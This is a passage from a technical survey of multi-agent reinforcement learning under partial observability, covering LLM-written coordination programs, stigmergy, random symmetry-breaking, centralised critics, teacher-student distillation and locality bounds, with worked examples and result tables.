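Until recently, these results suggested that coordinating with strangers would require new learning algorithms. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, instead had language models write the policies as computer programs. Each model was told to write a program that would work with unknown partners. It had two hours to write and revise the program, and could test it only in self-play. The finished programs ran without the language model, using only local observations and private memory.

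One test was a kitchen game in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes. In one layout only one cook sees the recipe, and in another the cooks have to form a convention during play.

| Policy | Recipe layout: own partner | Recipe layout: partner from another run | Convention layout: own partner | Convention layout: partner from another run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 172 | 36 | 145 | −81 |
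| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 198 | 191 | 161 | 155 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | 196 | 174 | 172 |

The programs signal which convention they will use, detect when the partner departs from it, and switch to another. Part of their success may come from what the models already had in common. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the benchmark's six layouts, so it was probably not recalling solutions, but two programs written by the same model may still reflect similar tendencies. Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together, though these models may have been trained on much of the same text. In Hanabi, the programs scored below the best trained networks, both with their own partners and with partners from other runs. Chirra and colleagues suspect that updating beliefs over a long history is hard to write as code.

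### Reading a teammate's movements

In the recipe layout, the cook who cannot see the recipe can infer it from the ingredients the other cook carries. This is another belief update, with the teammate's action $a_j$ as the evidence:

$$P(s \mid a_j) \propto P(a_j \mid s)\, P(s)$$

Suppose a forager sees a teammate walk west. Food is equally likely to be to the teammate's west or east, and the teammate has seen it with probability 0.5. A teammate that has seen the food walks towards it with probability 0.9, and one that hasn't is equally likely to go either way. If the food is in the west, the teammate walks west with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, and if it is in the east, with probability 0.3. The forager should therefore put the probability that the food is in the west at 0.7, or at 0.9 if it knows that the teammate has seen the food.

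The calculation depends on the teammate's policy, so it can be wrong when the teammate is unfamiliar. If the teammate always patrols westward, its movement gives no information about the food. Two foragers that have seen no food may follow each other, each taking the other's movement as a sign of food.

The observer must also be able to see its teammate. *OvercookedV2* (2025), which introduced the kitchen benchmark used here, restricts each cook's view and gives some information to only one of them, so that the cooks have to coordinate. In the experiments of *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play*, the cooks' views overlapped in only 262 of 400 time steps, and when they did, they shared an average of 11 of the 50 cells in each view. An uninformed cook may therefore have only a few steps to notice what its partner is carrying.

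An agent can also choose its actions partly to inform others. *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (2025) studied a controller that encodes messages in its actions for a receiver that observes the resulting states. Sending more information this way reduces the reward the controller can earn from its task. In a team, better coordination might make up for that loss, but the paper leaves this to future research.

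### Marks in the environment

An agent can use a teammate's movements only if it is there to see them, but a mark can remain after the teammate has left. Ants, for example, lay chemical trails that other ants follow. Biologists call coordination through such traces stigmergy.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Aina and Ha (2025) tested artificial marks in a simulated digging task. Up to eight robots fetch pellets through a narrow tunnel and carry them home. At each step, a robot moves in one of four directions or stops. It observes its own position and activity, its distances to the pellets and home, and the marks in neighbouring cells. If it tries to enter an occupied cell, it stays where it is until it chooses a free one, so robots travelling in opposite directions can block the tunnel.

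Each mark records whether a robot was in the cell, what it was doing and whether it was carrying a pellet. The occupancy value fades according to

$$\rho(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,\rho(t) + \beta$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate of decay and $\beta$ the reinforcement from new activity. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and no robot returns, a mark of 1 falls to 0.35 after ten steps. A strong mark therefore means that a robot passed recently.

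Teams of four robots trained without marks often jammed in the tunnel. With marks, the robots learned to space themselves out before entering and to give way inside. Teams of five jammed even with marks. To overcome this, Aina and Ha trained two robots first and then added others one at a time, keeping the earlier robots' policies fixed. Some robots then learned to stay idle while the others worked.

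The following table gives the number of pellets delivered per episode. Independent DQN trains each robot separately, while MAPPO uses the whole team's information during training.

| Method | 1 robot | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and staged training | 46 | 87 | 102 | 115 | 114 | 105 | 109 | 110 |
| Independent DQN | 43 | 63 | 99 | 73 | 79 | 43 | 32 | 35 |
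| MAPPO | 43 | 99 | 92 | 57 | 21 | 22 | 3 | 2 |

Marks and staged training prevented the collapse seen with the other methods, although eight robots delivered slightly fewer pellets than four. Staged training also contributed, so the table does not isolate the effect of the marks. The map of marks included the number of robots in the tunnel divided by its length, which Aina and Ha describe as a key reason the method scaled. A robot at home could not get that figure from its immediate surroundings. Real robots would need some way to maintain the map, such as synchronised servers or radio tags. The simulation also assumes that robots read the marks without error.

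### Identical agents and chance

Suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor with a passing place on each side. They run the same deterministic policy and have identical observations, each seeing a robot straight ahead, so they either both advance or both wait. Memory doesn't help if their histories are also identical.

*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) reduces this problem to the XOR game, in which two agents choose between two actions and score 1 if their choices differ. A shared deterministic policy always scores 0. If each agent tosses its own coin, they succeed half the time. When $n$ agents must each choose a different action from $n$ options, independent random choices succeed with probability $n!/n^n$, which is 22% for three agents and under 4% for five.

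Every Dec-POMDP has a deterministic optimal joint policy. In the XOR game, for example, agent 1 can always choose the first action and agent 2 the second. Patil and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the agents run copies of one policy and have nothing to tell them apart. Many training methods use one policy for all agents because it makes learning more efficient. Giving each agent an identity number would let them solve the game without choosing actions at random.

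Without identity numbers, the agents can draw random numbers and share them. They can then all follow the same rule, such as "the agent with the highest number takes the first action, the next highest takes the second, and so on". This works unless two numbers are equal. If each agent draws $k$ random bits, the probability that all $n$ numbers differ is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{i}{2^k}\right)$$

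Patil and colleagues prove that this is also the best success rate that identical agents can achieve by sharing $k$ bits each. Two agents succeed half the time with one bit each and 99.9% of the time with ten.

Their neural network, Diamond Attention, applies this idea to learned policies. At every step, each agent broadcasts a random number between 0 and 1 and ignores teammates with lower numbers. The agent with the highest number considers only the task, while the others also consider the agents ranked above them. The network solved the XOR game every time with both two and three agents. When most other methods chose randomly, they succeeded 50% of the time with two agents and 22% with three. When they always took their preferred action, they never succeeded. One other method succeeded every time by having the agents act in a fixed order.

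They also tried the network in a lightweight version of the StarCraft challenge. It trained on battles with five units per side and then, without further training, won 49.7% of battles with eight per side. Versions without the ranking, or with unstructured noise in its place, won none of these larger battles. But the ranking hurt performance in the training scenario, where the network won 83% of battles and the other two versions won all of them.

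Randomness makes little difference when the agents' observations already differ. In a food collection task, the network did about as well without the ranking, because agents in different places see food in different directions. Learning to use the random numbers can also be hard. A network trained with two agents and three actions failed completely when a third agent joined, and training with five agents did not converge.

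These teams do not act on purely local information, because every agent receives its teammates' random numbers. Private coin tosses can be enough if agents can retry after a failure. In the corridor, each robot could advance or step aside with equal probability. The robots would get past each other unless both made the same choice, so the chance of success within five tries would be 31 in 32. Once their positions differ, they can return to a deterministic policy.

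### Messages between neighbours

A random number helps agents divide up the work but reveals nothing about the world. Messages can also carry beliefs. Zhaikhan, Khammassi and Sayed (2025), in *Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Settings under Partially Observable Environments*, studied agents that exchange beliefs with their neighbours in a communication network. At each step, agent $k$ first updates its belief $\mu_k$ using its own observation $\xi_k$, then combines the result $\psi_k$ with those of its neighbours:

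$$\psi_k(s) \propto L_k(\xi_k \mid s)\,\mu_k(s)^{1-\sigma}, \qquad \mu_k(s) \propto \prod_{\ell} \psi_\ell(s)^{c_{\ell k}}$$

Here $L_k$ is the probability of the observation in state $s$, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly old evidence fades. The weights $c_{\ell k}$ add up to one, so the product is a weighted geometric average.

The method was tested on a row of pistons that push a ball to the left by moving up and down. Each piston detects only whether the ball is above itself or an adjacent piston. Suppose there are five pistons and the ball is equally likely to be above any of them. Pistons 2 and 4 both detect the ball, which points to positions 1 to 3 for piston 2 and positions 3 to 5 for piston 4. If a detection has a likelihood of 0.9 for nearby positions and 0.1 for the others, each piston gives position 3 a probability of 0.31, the same as its two other nearby positions. When the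 two pistons take an equally weighted geometric average of their beliefs and normalize it, position 3 has a probability of 0.43 and every other position has 0.14.

Combining the raw observations would raise position 3 further, to 0.69. Averaging is more cautious, but it prevents an observation from gaining weight each time it passes around the network.

Zhaikhan and colleagues prove that, if the state changes slowly enough, policies learned from these estimates can come arbitrarily close to those learned from the true state. In the simulation, most errors occurred just after the ball moved, while the agents still considered its old position more likely. The results were closer to those with full information when the probability of the state changing at each step was 0.125 than when it was 0.25. The method also requires each agent to know in advance how likely its observations are in every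 state.

With such messages, an agent's action depends on its neighbours' observations as well as its own history. After a second exchange, it also depends on the observations of its neighbours' neighbours. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (2025) notes that if the agents share all their actions and observations, their task becomes one large single-agent problem. A piston that senses three positions but receives beliefs from the whole row therefore has much more than local information, as do language-model agents that pool their evidence by exchanging messages.

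## Training local policies with information the agents will not have

Centralised training with decentralised execution is possible because most training takes place in a simulator, which holds the full state of the world and every agent's history. A simulated warehouse, for example, stores the position of every robot and shelf, even when each robot's policy receives only a 3x3 window.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the dominant approach in cooperative multi-agent learning. The best-known algorithms that use it, VDN, QMIX and MAPPO, are four to nine years old. VDN and QMIX combine the agents' separate value estimates during training, while MAPPO trains each policy with a value estimate that covers the whole team.

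### Independent learning

The baseline is independent learning, which uses no central information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the update for agent $i$ as

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}_i\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)\big]$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the weights of the agent's neural network. The gradient of the logarithm gives the direction in which to change those weights to make action $a_i$ more likely. The advantage $\hat{A}_i$ estimates how much better the action turned out than the agent's average in that situation, so training makes actions that beat the average more likely and those that fall below it less likely. A recurrent policy uses the history $h_i$ in place of $o_i$.

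Non-stationarity is one weakness of this method. Another appears even if the teammates' policies stay still for a while. In the Climb Game, which Claus and Boutilier published in 1998, two agents each choose one of three actions and share the payoff:

| Agent 1's action | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
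| C | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |

The best outcome is for both agents to play A. But if both start by choosing at random, A earns agent 1 an average of −6.3, and C earns 3.7. C also has the best average for agent 2, so both learn to favour C. Each would have to keep playing A, at a loss, for the other to discover that A is worth playing. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) ran this game 50 times in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, and independent learners settled on C, with a payoff of 5.

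### Splitting one team value among the agents

An algorithm with access to the whole team could learn the value of every joint action, $Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$, and so find that A with A is worth 11. But a large team has too many joint actions to learn one by one, and an agent that has only its own history cannot look up the best one. Value factorisation addresses both problems by building $Q_{tot}$ from one value function per agent, $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$. Training adjusts these functions together so that $Q_{tot}$ predicts the team's reward. Afterwards, each agent picks the action with the highest value under its own $Q_i$.

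This works only if the individually best actions together form the jointly best action. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *CTDS*, write this condition, called individual-global-max, as

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1),\, \dots,\, \arg\max_{a_N} Q_N(h_N, a_N)\Big)$$

VDN (value decomposition networks) satisfies it with a plain sum:

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

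If one agent switches to an action with a higher $Q_i$, the total rises by the same amount whatever the others do. But a sum is too simple for many tasks. Suppose two foragers earn 1 if both lift and 0 otherwise. The closest sum, with all four outcomes weighted equally, gives 0.75 when both lift, 0.25 when one does and −0.25 when neither does. These values are wrong, although lifting still has the highest value for each agent.

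QMIX replaces the sum with a small neural network, the mixer. Its weights depend on the full state, which VDN ignores, and they are never negative. The total therefore never falls when an individual value rises:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

A monotonic function of this kind can represent the lifting game exactly. If each agent gives lifting a value of 1 and waiting a value of 0, then $\max(0,\, Q_1 + Q_2 - 1)$ produces all four payoffs.

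Now suppose that a forager that lifts alone damages its motor, which costs the team 1 point:

| | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 lifts |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 waits** | 0 | −1 |
| **Agent 1 lifts** | −1 | 1 |

No monotonic mixer can represent this table, because whether agent 1 should lift depends on what agent 2 does, and the mixer allows only one ranking of agent 1's actions. If agent 1 values lifting at least as highly as waiting, switching from waiting to lifting cannot lower the total, but when agent 2 waits, the switch lowers the payoff from 0 to −1. If agent 1 values lifting less, the switch cannot raise the total, but when agent 2 lifts, it raises the payoff from −1 to 1.

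The mixer can then only produce an approximation, which depends on the data. If the agents try all four combinations equally often, the monotonic fit with the smallest squared error gives 1 to lifting together and −0.67 to the other three combinations, so the agents still learn to lift. If each agent waits 90% of the time, the best fit gives 0 to waiting together and −0.89 to the other three. The agents then prefer to wait, and the data they collect next reinforce the mistake.

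Later methods relaxed the restriction. QPLEX, for example, adds a correction to the individual values that is zero when every agent takes its best action and negative otherwise. Zhao and colleagues note that QPLEX can represent every value function that meets the individual-global-max condition, including the one in the table above.

### Critics that receive more than the policies

MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) leaves the policies separate and centralises the estimate that trains them. Researchers call the policy the actor and the value estimate the critic. Since only training uses the critic, it can take any input the simulator provides. In its simplest one-step form, the gradient is

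$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\big], \qquad \hat{A} = r + \gamma V(\mathbf{h}', s') - V(\mathbf{h}, s)$$

where $V$ is the central critic and the primes mark the next time step. The policy still receives only $h_i$. The one difference from independent learning is that the advantage now comes from a critic that takes the team's histories and the state. MAPPO also limits how far a single update can change the probability of an action.

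Early papers on central critics expected them to encourage cooperation and make training more stable. Lyu and colleagues showed in 2021 that neither follows. Once both kinds of critic have finished learning, a decentralised critic's value is the average of the central critic's values over everything the agent cannot observe:

$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\big]$$

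The other factor in the gradient, $\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, depends only on the agent's own history and action. Over many samples, the central critic's values therefore average to the decentralised ones, and the expected gradient is the same with either critic. In the Climb Game, the central critic assigns the joint action (A, A) its correct value of 11, but agent 1's update for A still averages the payoffs 11, −30 and 0. Teams with central critics also settled on C, while a single controller choosing both actions always found the payoff of 11.

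Centralised and decentralised critics differ in the variance of the gradient, which is how much it scatters around its average. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with two agents making breakfast. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earn 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. If agent 2 picks its drink at random, a decentralised critic gives cereal a steady value of 1.5, while a centralised critic gives it 3 or 0, depending on the drink. Both push agent 1 towards cereal, but the centralised critic does so less steadily.

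Hidden observations add variance in the same way. In a guessing game, each agent tries to match a random bit that only its partner sees. The team earns 10 if both succeed, −10 if both fail and 0 otherwise. The agents can instead jointly take a safe option worth 5, which is best because guessing earns 0 on average. Agents with decentralised critics reliably found the safe option, while those with a central critic were less stable. This instability increased when the stakes rose from 10 to 100 and decreased with larger batches of data.

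These results assume accurate critics, and a decentralised critic is harder to make accurate. The returns it learns from vary with teammates' actions that it doesn't receive as input, and its estimates go out of date as those teammates change their policies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* credits centralised training with resolving non-stationarity, which is fair for the critic, but the policy still has to average over its teammates' possible actions.

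A critic can also take the state alone, which is often shorter and easier to learn from than a set of histories. But *A Deeper Understanding of State-Based Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2022) proved that this can bias the gradient, making it wrong even on average. In the tiger problem, for example, the state is the same whether the agents have heard matching sounds or conflicting ones, so a state-only critic gives both cases the same value. It also gives the same value before and after listening, because the tiger has not moved. With no discounting, these two values cancel in the formula for $\hat{A}$ and leave only the reward of −2, so listening looks like a loss whatever the agents hear.

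The remedy is to give the critic both the histories and the state. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which brings these results together, compares the options as follows, assuming fully trained critics:

| Critic's input | Expected gradient | Variance of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| the agent's own history | correct | lowest |
| all agents' histories | correct | the same or higher |
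| all histories and the state | correct | the same or higher again |
| the state only | can be wrong | where the values are unbiased, at least as high as with all histories |

No critic performed best in every experiment. In the tiger problem, agents trained with a central history critic stopped listening and immediately opened an agreed door, which earns −15 on average, while agents with decentralised critics did better. In a task where two agents must catch a moving target at the same moment, the central critic fell behind the decentralised ones as the grid grew from 4x4 to 12x12. On most other tasks, including three easy StarCraft scenarios, the two performed about equally.

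Lyu and colleagues repeated the training on one of those tasks with several sensing ranges. Three predators chase a faster prey for 25 steps, and the team earns 10 points when any of them touches it. Each predator detects its teammates, the prey and two landmarks only within the set range. The two critics performed similarly, so pooling the predators' histories during training did not noticeably make up for what each one could not detect. In the later paper, adding the state to the histories improved results in predator-prey, especially late in training.

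State-only critics did best in most of the StarCraft scenarios that Lyu, Baisero and colleagues tested. In these scenarios, an agent observes the state with distant units masked out, and those units rarely affect what it should do. The critic that used both histories and state did best in the tiger problem, box pushing and a maze-cleaning task, where agents have to gather information or work out where a teammate is. The state-only critic's bias helped in one case, where two agents could push a box to a near target for 10 points or a far one for 100, and only that critic led them to the far one. *On Centralized Critics* recommends histories plus state as the default for an unfamiliar task.

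### Recent evidence on when central information helps

In newer comparisons, the benefit of a central critic depends on the task. *TABX* (2026), which introduces a fast battle simulator, varies how much a critic needs the global state to estimate values correctly. A central critic offered little or no advantage when local observations were enough, but its estimates were much more accurate when the value depended on facts that individual agents could not observe. Performance followed the same pattern.

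*Decentralized Navigation of a Cable-Towed Load using Quadrupedal Robot Team via MARL* (2025) reports that giving the critic global and privileged state information during training lowered value error and raised reward for two four-legged robots towing a load. The method restarts the critic from random weights at every iteration, so the critic has to become accurate quickly, which favours informative inputs. But the experiment added both kinds of information at once, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of knowing about the other robot.

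Central information can also help when the algorithm trains only part of the team. In *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to work with teammates whose policies they did not control. Critics that included those teammates' histories matched or beat critics that left them out in both learning speed and final return.

This is consistent with the result that central and decentralised critics give the same expected gradient, because that result applies to critics that have finished learning. In practice, the policy changes before the critic catches up. The extra information helps when it makes the critic accurate sooner and this gain outweighs the additional variance.

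### Learning from a teacher that sees more

Central information can enter training more directly, through a teacher. The idea is to train a policy that sees everything, then train a student with local observations to imitate it. In *CTDS*, the teacher is a set of value functions with an unlimited sensing range, combined by the mixer of VDN, QMIX or QPLEX. The student has separate networks of the same design, which receive only what lies within its sensing range. While the teacher plays and learns, the student learns to reproduce its values by minimising

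$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{a} \big(\hat{Q}_i(\hat{h}_i, a) - Q_i(h_i, a)\big)^2$$

where the hats mark the teacher's values and its fuller histories. Only the student remains after training.

Zhao and colleagues tested this in StarCraft with a sensing range of 2, far below the standard 9. These are the win rates with QMIX's mixer after two million steps, averaged over five runs:

| Scenario | Ordinary QMIX | Teacher | Student |
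|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 21.2% | 66.9% | 48.1% |
| 9 marines against 11 | 6.9% | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| 27 marines against 30 | 8.8% | 58.8% | 42.5% |
| mixed armies with medical units | 20.6% | 80.6% | 28.1% |
| 2 colossi against 64 zerglings | 69.4% | 82.5% | 80.6% |

The student beat ordinary QMIX in every scenario, by 16.7 percentage points on average, even though both act on the same local observations. It kept 85% of the teacher's lead over QMIX against the zerglings, but only an eighth with mixed armies.

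Zhao and colleagues also varied the sensing range from 1 to 8 in the zergling scenario, training for one million steps. The student's win rate rose only slowly with range, while ordinary QMIX's win rate depended heavily on it, so the student's lead was largest when the range was shortest. This suggests that a teacher can partly substitute for better sensors, although the evidence comes from one scenario with only two agents.

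#### The limit of imitation

A teacher's behaviour can be a poor model for a student that lacks the teacher's information. Suppose one of two doors gives a reward of +1 and the other −1, and each door is equally likely to be the good one. The teacher can see which door is good and opens it at once. The student cannot see this, but it can look before opening a door, for a penalty of 0.1.

The teacher opens the left door half the time and the right door half the time, and it never looks. A student that copies these actions without knowing the reason for them opens a door at random and earns

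$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0$$

A student that looks first always opens the good door and earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. More demonstrations don't close this gap, because none of them includes looking. *On Centralized Critics* makes the related point that an agent doesn't need to gather information when the state is known, which is also why a state-only critic gives no credit for gathering it.

Copying can fail even when there is nothing to look for. In the two-bit game, a teacher that sees both bits always has both agents output the AND. An agent that sees a 0 can copy this perfectly. An agent that sees a 1 finds that the teacher outputs 1 half the time, and if it copies that frequency, the team succeeds with probability

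$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}\right) = \tfrac{9}{16}$$

The four terms cover the cases (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Always outputting 0 would succeed three times in four.

*CTDS* avoids the simplest form of this problem because the student copies values instead of actions. Zhao and colleagues prove that the student learns the average of the teacher's values over the information the student lacks. In the two-door example, that average is 0 for opening either door and 0.9 for looking, because looking reduces the reward by 0.1 and the teacher then opens the good door. The student therefore looks, provided the teacher tried looking often enough during training to learn its value.

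The right answer here is partly luck. The teacher's value for looking is 0.9 because the teacher will have the good door's location at the next step in any case, not because looking reveals it. If we add a third option, waiting, which reduces the reward by 0.05 and reveals nothing, the teacher's value for it is 0.95, so the student waits instead of looking. It has no new information at the next step, so it waits again. With ten steps available, it waits nine times and then opens a door at random, for an average total reward of −0.45.

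Some methods start with central information and fade it out during training. *TANDEM* (2026) argues that a policy formed with that information can still be shaped by it after it is removed, and instead withdraws and reinstates the central critic. It extends this criticism to central critics in general, but that goes too far for a fully trained critic that takes every agent's history as input, since the expected gradient is the same as with local critics. The criticism is stronger for imitation. A student that has learned to open doors by copying its teacher has never looked for information itself, and removing the teacher doesn't give it a reason to start. It has to try looking and learn from the reward that follows.

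## When nearby information is enough

The worst-case hardness of Dec-POMDPs comes from tasks like the tiling game, where an agent's answer has to fit what its teammate has seen. Many practical tasks are easier. A traffic light rarely needs to respond to a queue on the far side of the city, because those cars take a long time to arrive and many turn off on the way. Theorems now make this intuition precise for agents at fixed points in a network, for agents that move, and for large groups of interchangeable agents.

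### Influence that fades with distance

Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, studied agents joined by a fixed network. Each agent observes its own state and uses it to choose an action. Its next state depends on that action, its current state and its neighbours' current states. Its reward depends only on its own state and action, and the team maximises the discounted average of all agents' rewards.

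One example is an epidemic. Each agent is either susceptible or infected and chooses a level of protection. Its chance of infection depends on that level and on how many of its neighbours are infected. An agent earns 1 for each step it stays healthy, minus a penalty for protection.

Let $Q_i$ be the expected discounted total of agent $i$'s rewards, given everyone's current states and actions. Call the agents within $k$ links of agent $i$ "near" and the rest "far". The network has the exponential decay property if, for some constant $c$ and some $\rho$ between 0 and 1,

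$$\big|Q_i(s_{\text{near}}, a_{\text{near}}, s_{\text{far}}, a_{\text{far}}) - Q_i(s_{\text{near}}, a_{\text{near}}, s'_{\text{far}}, a'_{\text{far}})\big| \le c\,\rho^{k+1}$$

for every agent, every $k$ and every joint policy of this kind. In other words, changing anything more than $k$ links away changes agent $i$'s prospects by at most $c\rho^{k+1}$.

Discounting is enough to guarantee this. An infection crosses at most one link per step, so a case $k+1$ links away cannot reach agent $i$ before step $k+1$. Agent $i$'s expected rewards up to step $k$ are therefore the same with or without it. Each later reward can change by at most $\bar r$, the largest possible reward, so the total change is at most

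$$\gamma^{k+1}\bar r + \gamma^{k+2}\bar r + \dots = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{k+1}$$

The property therefore always holds with $\rho = \gamma$ and $c = \bar r/(1-\gamma)$. Rewards in this model run from 0 to $\bar r$, so $c$ is also the largest difference that any change could make. The bound leaves the following share of that difference to agents beyond range $k$:

| Range $k$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
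|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 1 | 25% | 81% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 66% |
| 6 | 0.8% | 48% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 31% |
| 20 | under 0.0001% | 11% |

To bring the share below 1%, $k$ must be at least 6 when $\rho = 0.5$ and 43 when $\rho = 0.9$. The foraging experiments use a discount factor of 0.99, which would require a $k$ of at least 458, but their grid is only 10 cells wide. Discounting alone therefore gives no useful guarantee at that scale.

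Influence often fades faster than this, because infected people recover and queues clear. Suppose that, under any policy, the gap between the probabilities of agent $i$'s states and actions and their long-run values is multiplied by $\mu$ at each step. Qu and colleagues prove that $\rho$ is then $\gamma\mu$, with a different constant $c$. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\mu = 0.5$, $\rho$ is 0.495.

If future rewards count as much as present ones, discounting no longer weakens the effects of distant agents, which take time to arrive. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) gives a further condition under which a disturbance still fades exponentially as it spreads, and reports that this decay appeared in many randomly generated networks.

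### What a short range loses

It is tempting to read $\rho^{k+1}$ as the loss from giving agents a range of $k$, but Qu and colleagues' theorem concerns the error in a value estimate. Their agents exchange information with others up to $k$ links away during training, and the finished policies use only each agent's own state. The algorithm approaches a point where small changes to the policies bring almost no improvement, with a remaining error of order $\rho^{k+1}$. That point may still be far from the best joint policy. The theorem also needs several assumptions:

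- The network is fixed, and agents directly affect only their neighbours.
- Rewards are bounded, and each agent has finitely many states and actions.
- Under every policy, each combination of states and actions within $k$ links has at least some minimum probability of occurring after a fixed number of steps.
- The policies respond smoothly to changes in their parameters.

The third assumption makes training with a long range demanding. An agent with two states and two actions has four state-action combinations. In a line of agents, a range of 3 covers seven agents and 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations. In a square grid where each agent has four neighbours, it covers 25 agents and about 10¹⁵ combinations. If every agent is linked to every other, a range of 1 already covers the whole team. Later work such as *Causality Meets Locality* (2025) relies on the same decay property to restrict value functions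 to nearby agents.

In *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2022) gave the first bound on the loss from short-range policies in networks of this kind. They compared agents that observe everyone within $k$ links with a team whose members all see the whole network. The earlier argument doesn't apply here, because it assumes influence crosses one link per step. But an agent that sees the whole network can react immediately to an infection 20 links away, and its reaction then affects its neighbours.

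Their bound on the loss is proportional to $1/(k+1)^p$, where $k$ is the range, so it shrinks more slowly than an exponential. If $p = 2$, for example, extending the range from 1 to 9 divides the bound by 25. The exponent $p$ is larger when agents influence each other less.

The conditions are severe. The discount factor must be below 0.8, though Zhang and colleagues believe this limit comes from their proof technique. The current states of an agent and its neighbours, together with the agent's own action, must have only a weak effect on its next state. Reliable movement alone is enough to break this condition, because a robot that moves where it chooses has a strong effect on its own next state.

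The team must also receive a bonus for acting randomly. With a discount factor of 0.5 and two actions per agent, the bonus needs a weight more than 200 times the largest reward before the bound shrinks even as fast as $1/(k+1)$. A team with such a bonus acts almost at random whatever it sees, so distant information could hardly matter. However, Zhang and colleagues found that their algorithm performed well in a simulation that did not meet these conditions. They also note that in linear-quadratic control, which has linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the loss from a limited range does shrink exponentially.

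### Agents that move

A warehouse robot's neighbours change from minute to minute, so a fixed network describes its interactions poorly. *Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP* (DeWeese and Qu, 2024) instead uses distance to define which agents affect each other. Each agent moves at most one unit per step, and its movement depends only on its own state and action. Each agent earns its own rewards, and any two agents within an interaction radius $R$ of each other can also earn an extra reward or incur a penalty, for example for a collision.

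Agents also have a visibility radius $V$, which is larger than $R$. Two agents within $V$ of each other share their states and choose their actions together. So do agents connected by a chain in which each is within $V$ of the next.

Agents in different groups are more than $V$ apart. Since each moves at most one unit per step, the distance between them shrinks by at most 2, and they cannot come within $R$ of each other during the next

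$$c = \left\lfloor \frac{V-R}{2} \right\rfloor$$

steps. For example, with $R = 1$ and $V = 7$, two robots that cannot see each other have three steps in which no collision between them is possible. By the time they could collide, they have already had a chance to see each other and coordinate.

One of DeWeese and Qu's policies uses this buffer directly. Each group plans as if the task ended after $c$ more steps, takes the first action of the plan, and then plans again. Compared with the best policy $\pi^*$ for a team that sees everything, it loses at most

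$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le \frac{2\tilde r}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{c+1}$$

where $\tilde r$ is the largest size of the team's reward in one step. The fraction is the largest gap there could be between any two policies, so the percentages in the table above apply here too, with $c$ in place of $k$ and $\gamma$ in place of $\rho$. Each factor of $\gamma$ requires two more units of visibility. To bring the bound below 1% of the largest possible gap, $V$ must exceed $R$ by 12 units when $\gamma = 0.5$ and by 86 when $\gamma = 0.9$. (DeWeese and Qu summarise the rate as $\gamma^V$, but the bound itself shrinks as $\gamma^{V/2}$.)

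No general guarantee can be much better, because DeWeese and Qu constructed tasks in which even the best policy with limited visibility loses at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\tilde r\,\gamma^{c+2}/(1-\gamma)$. The loss on a particular task may still be far smaller.

This result may not apply to teams that cannot communicate, because agents linked in a chain act on the positions of agents they cannot see. With $V = 7$, for example, a row of 100 robots spaced 7 units apart forms one group, and the robot at one end acts on the position of the robot at the other. DeWeese and Qu leave open the case where each agent acts only on what lies within its own view.

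### Getting stuck at short range

When $V$ is barely larger than $R$, $c$ is zero and the guarantee is very weak. DeWeese and Qu (2025), in *Thinking Beyond Visibility*, examined what goes wrong in this case. In one example, two agents stand on a short line of squares. The leftmost square gives a reward of 200 per step and the rightmost gives 50. The agents receive a penalty of 500 if they occupy the same square. One agent starts on the leftmost square. The other starts two squares away and sees only one square in each direction.

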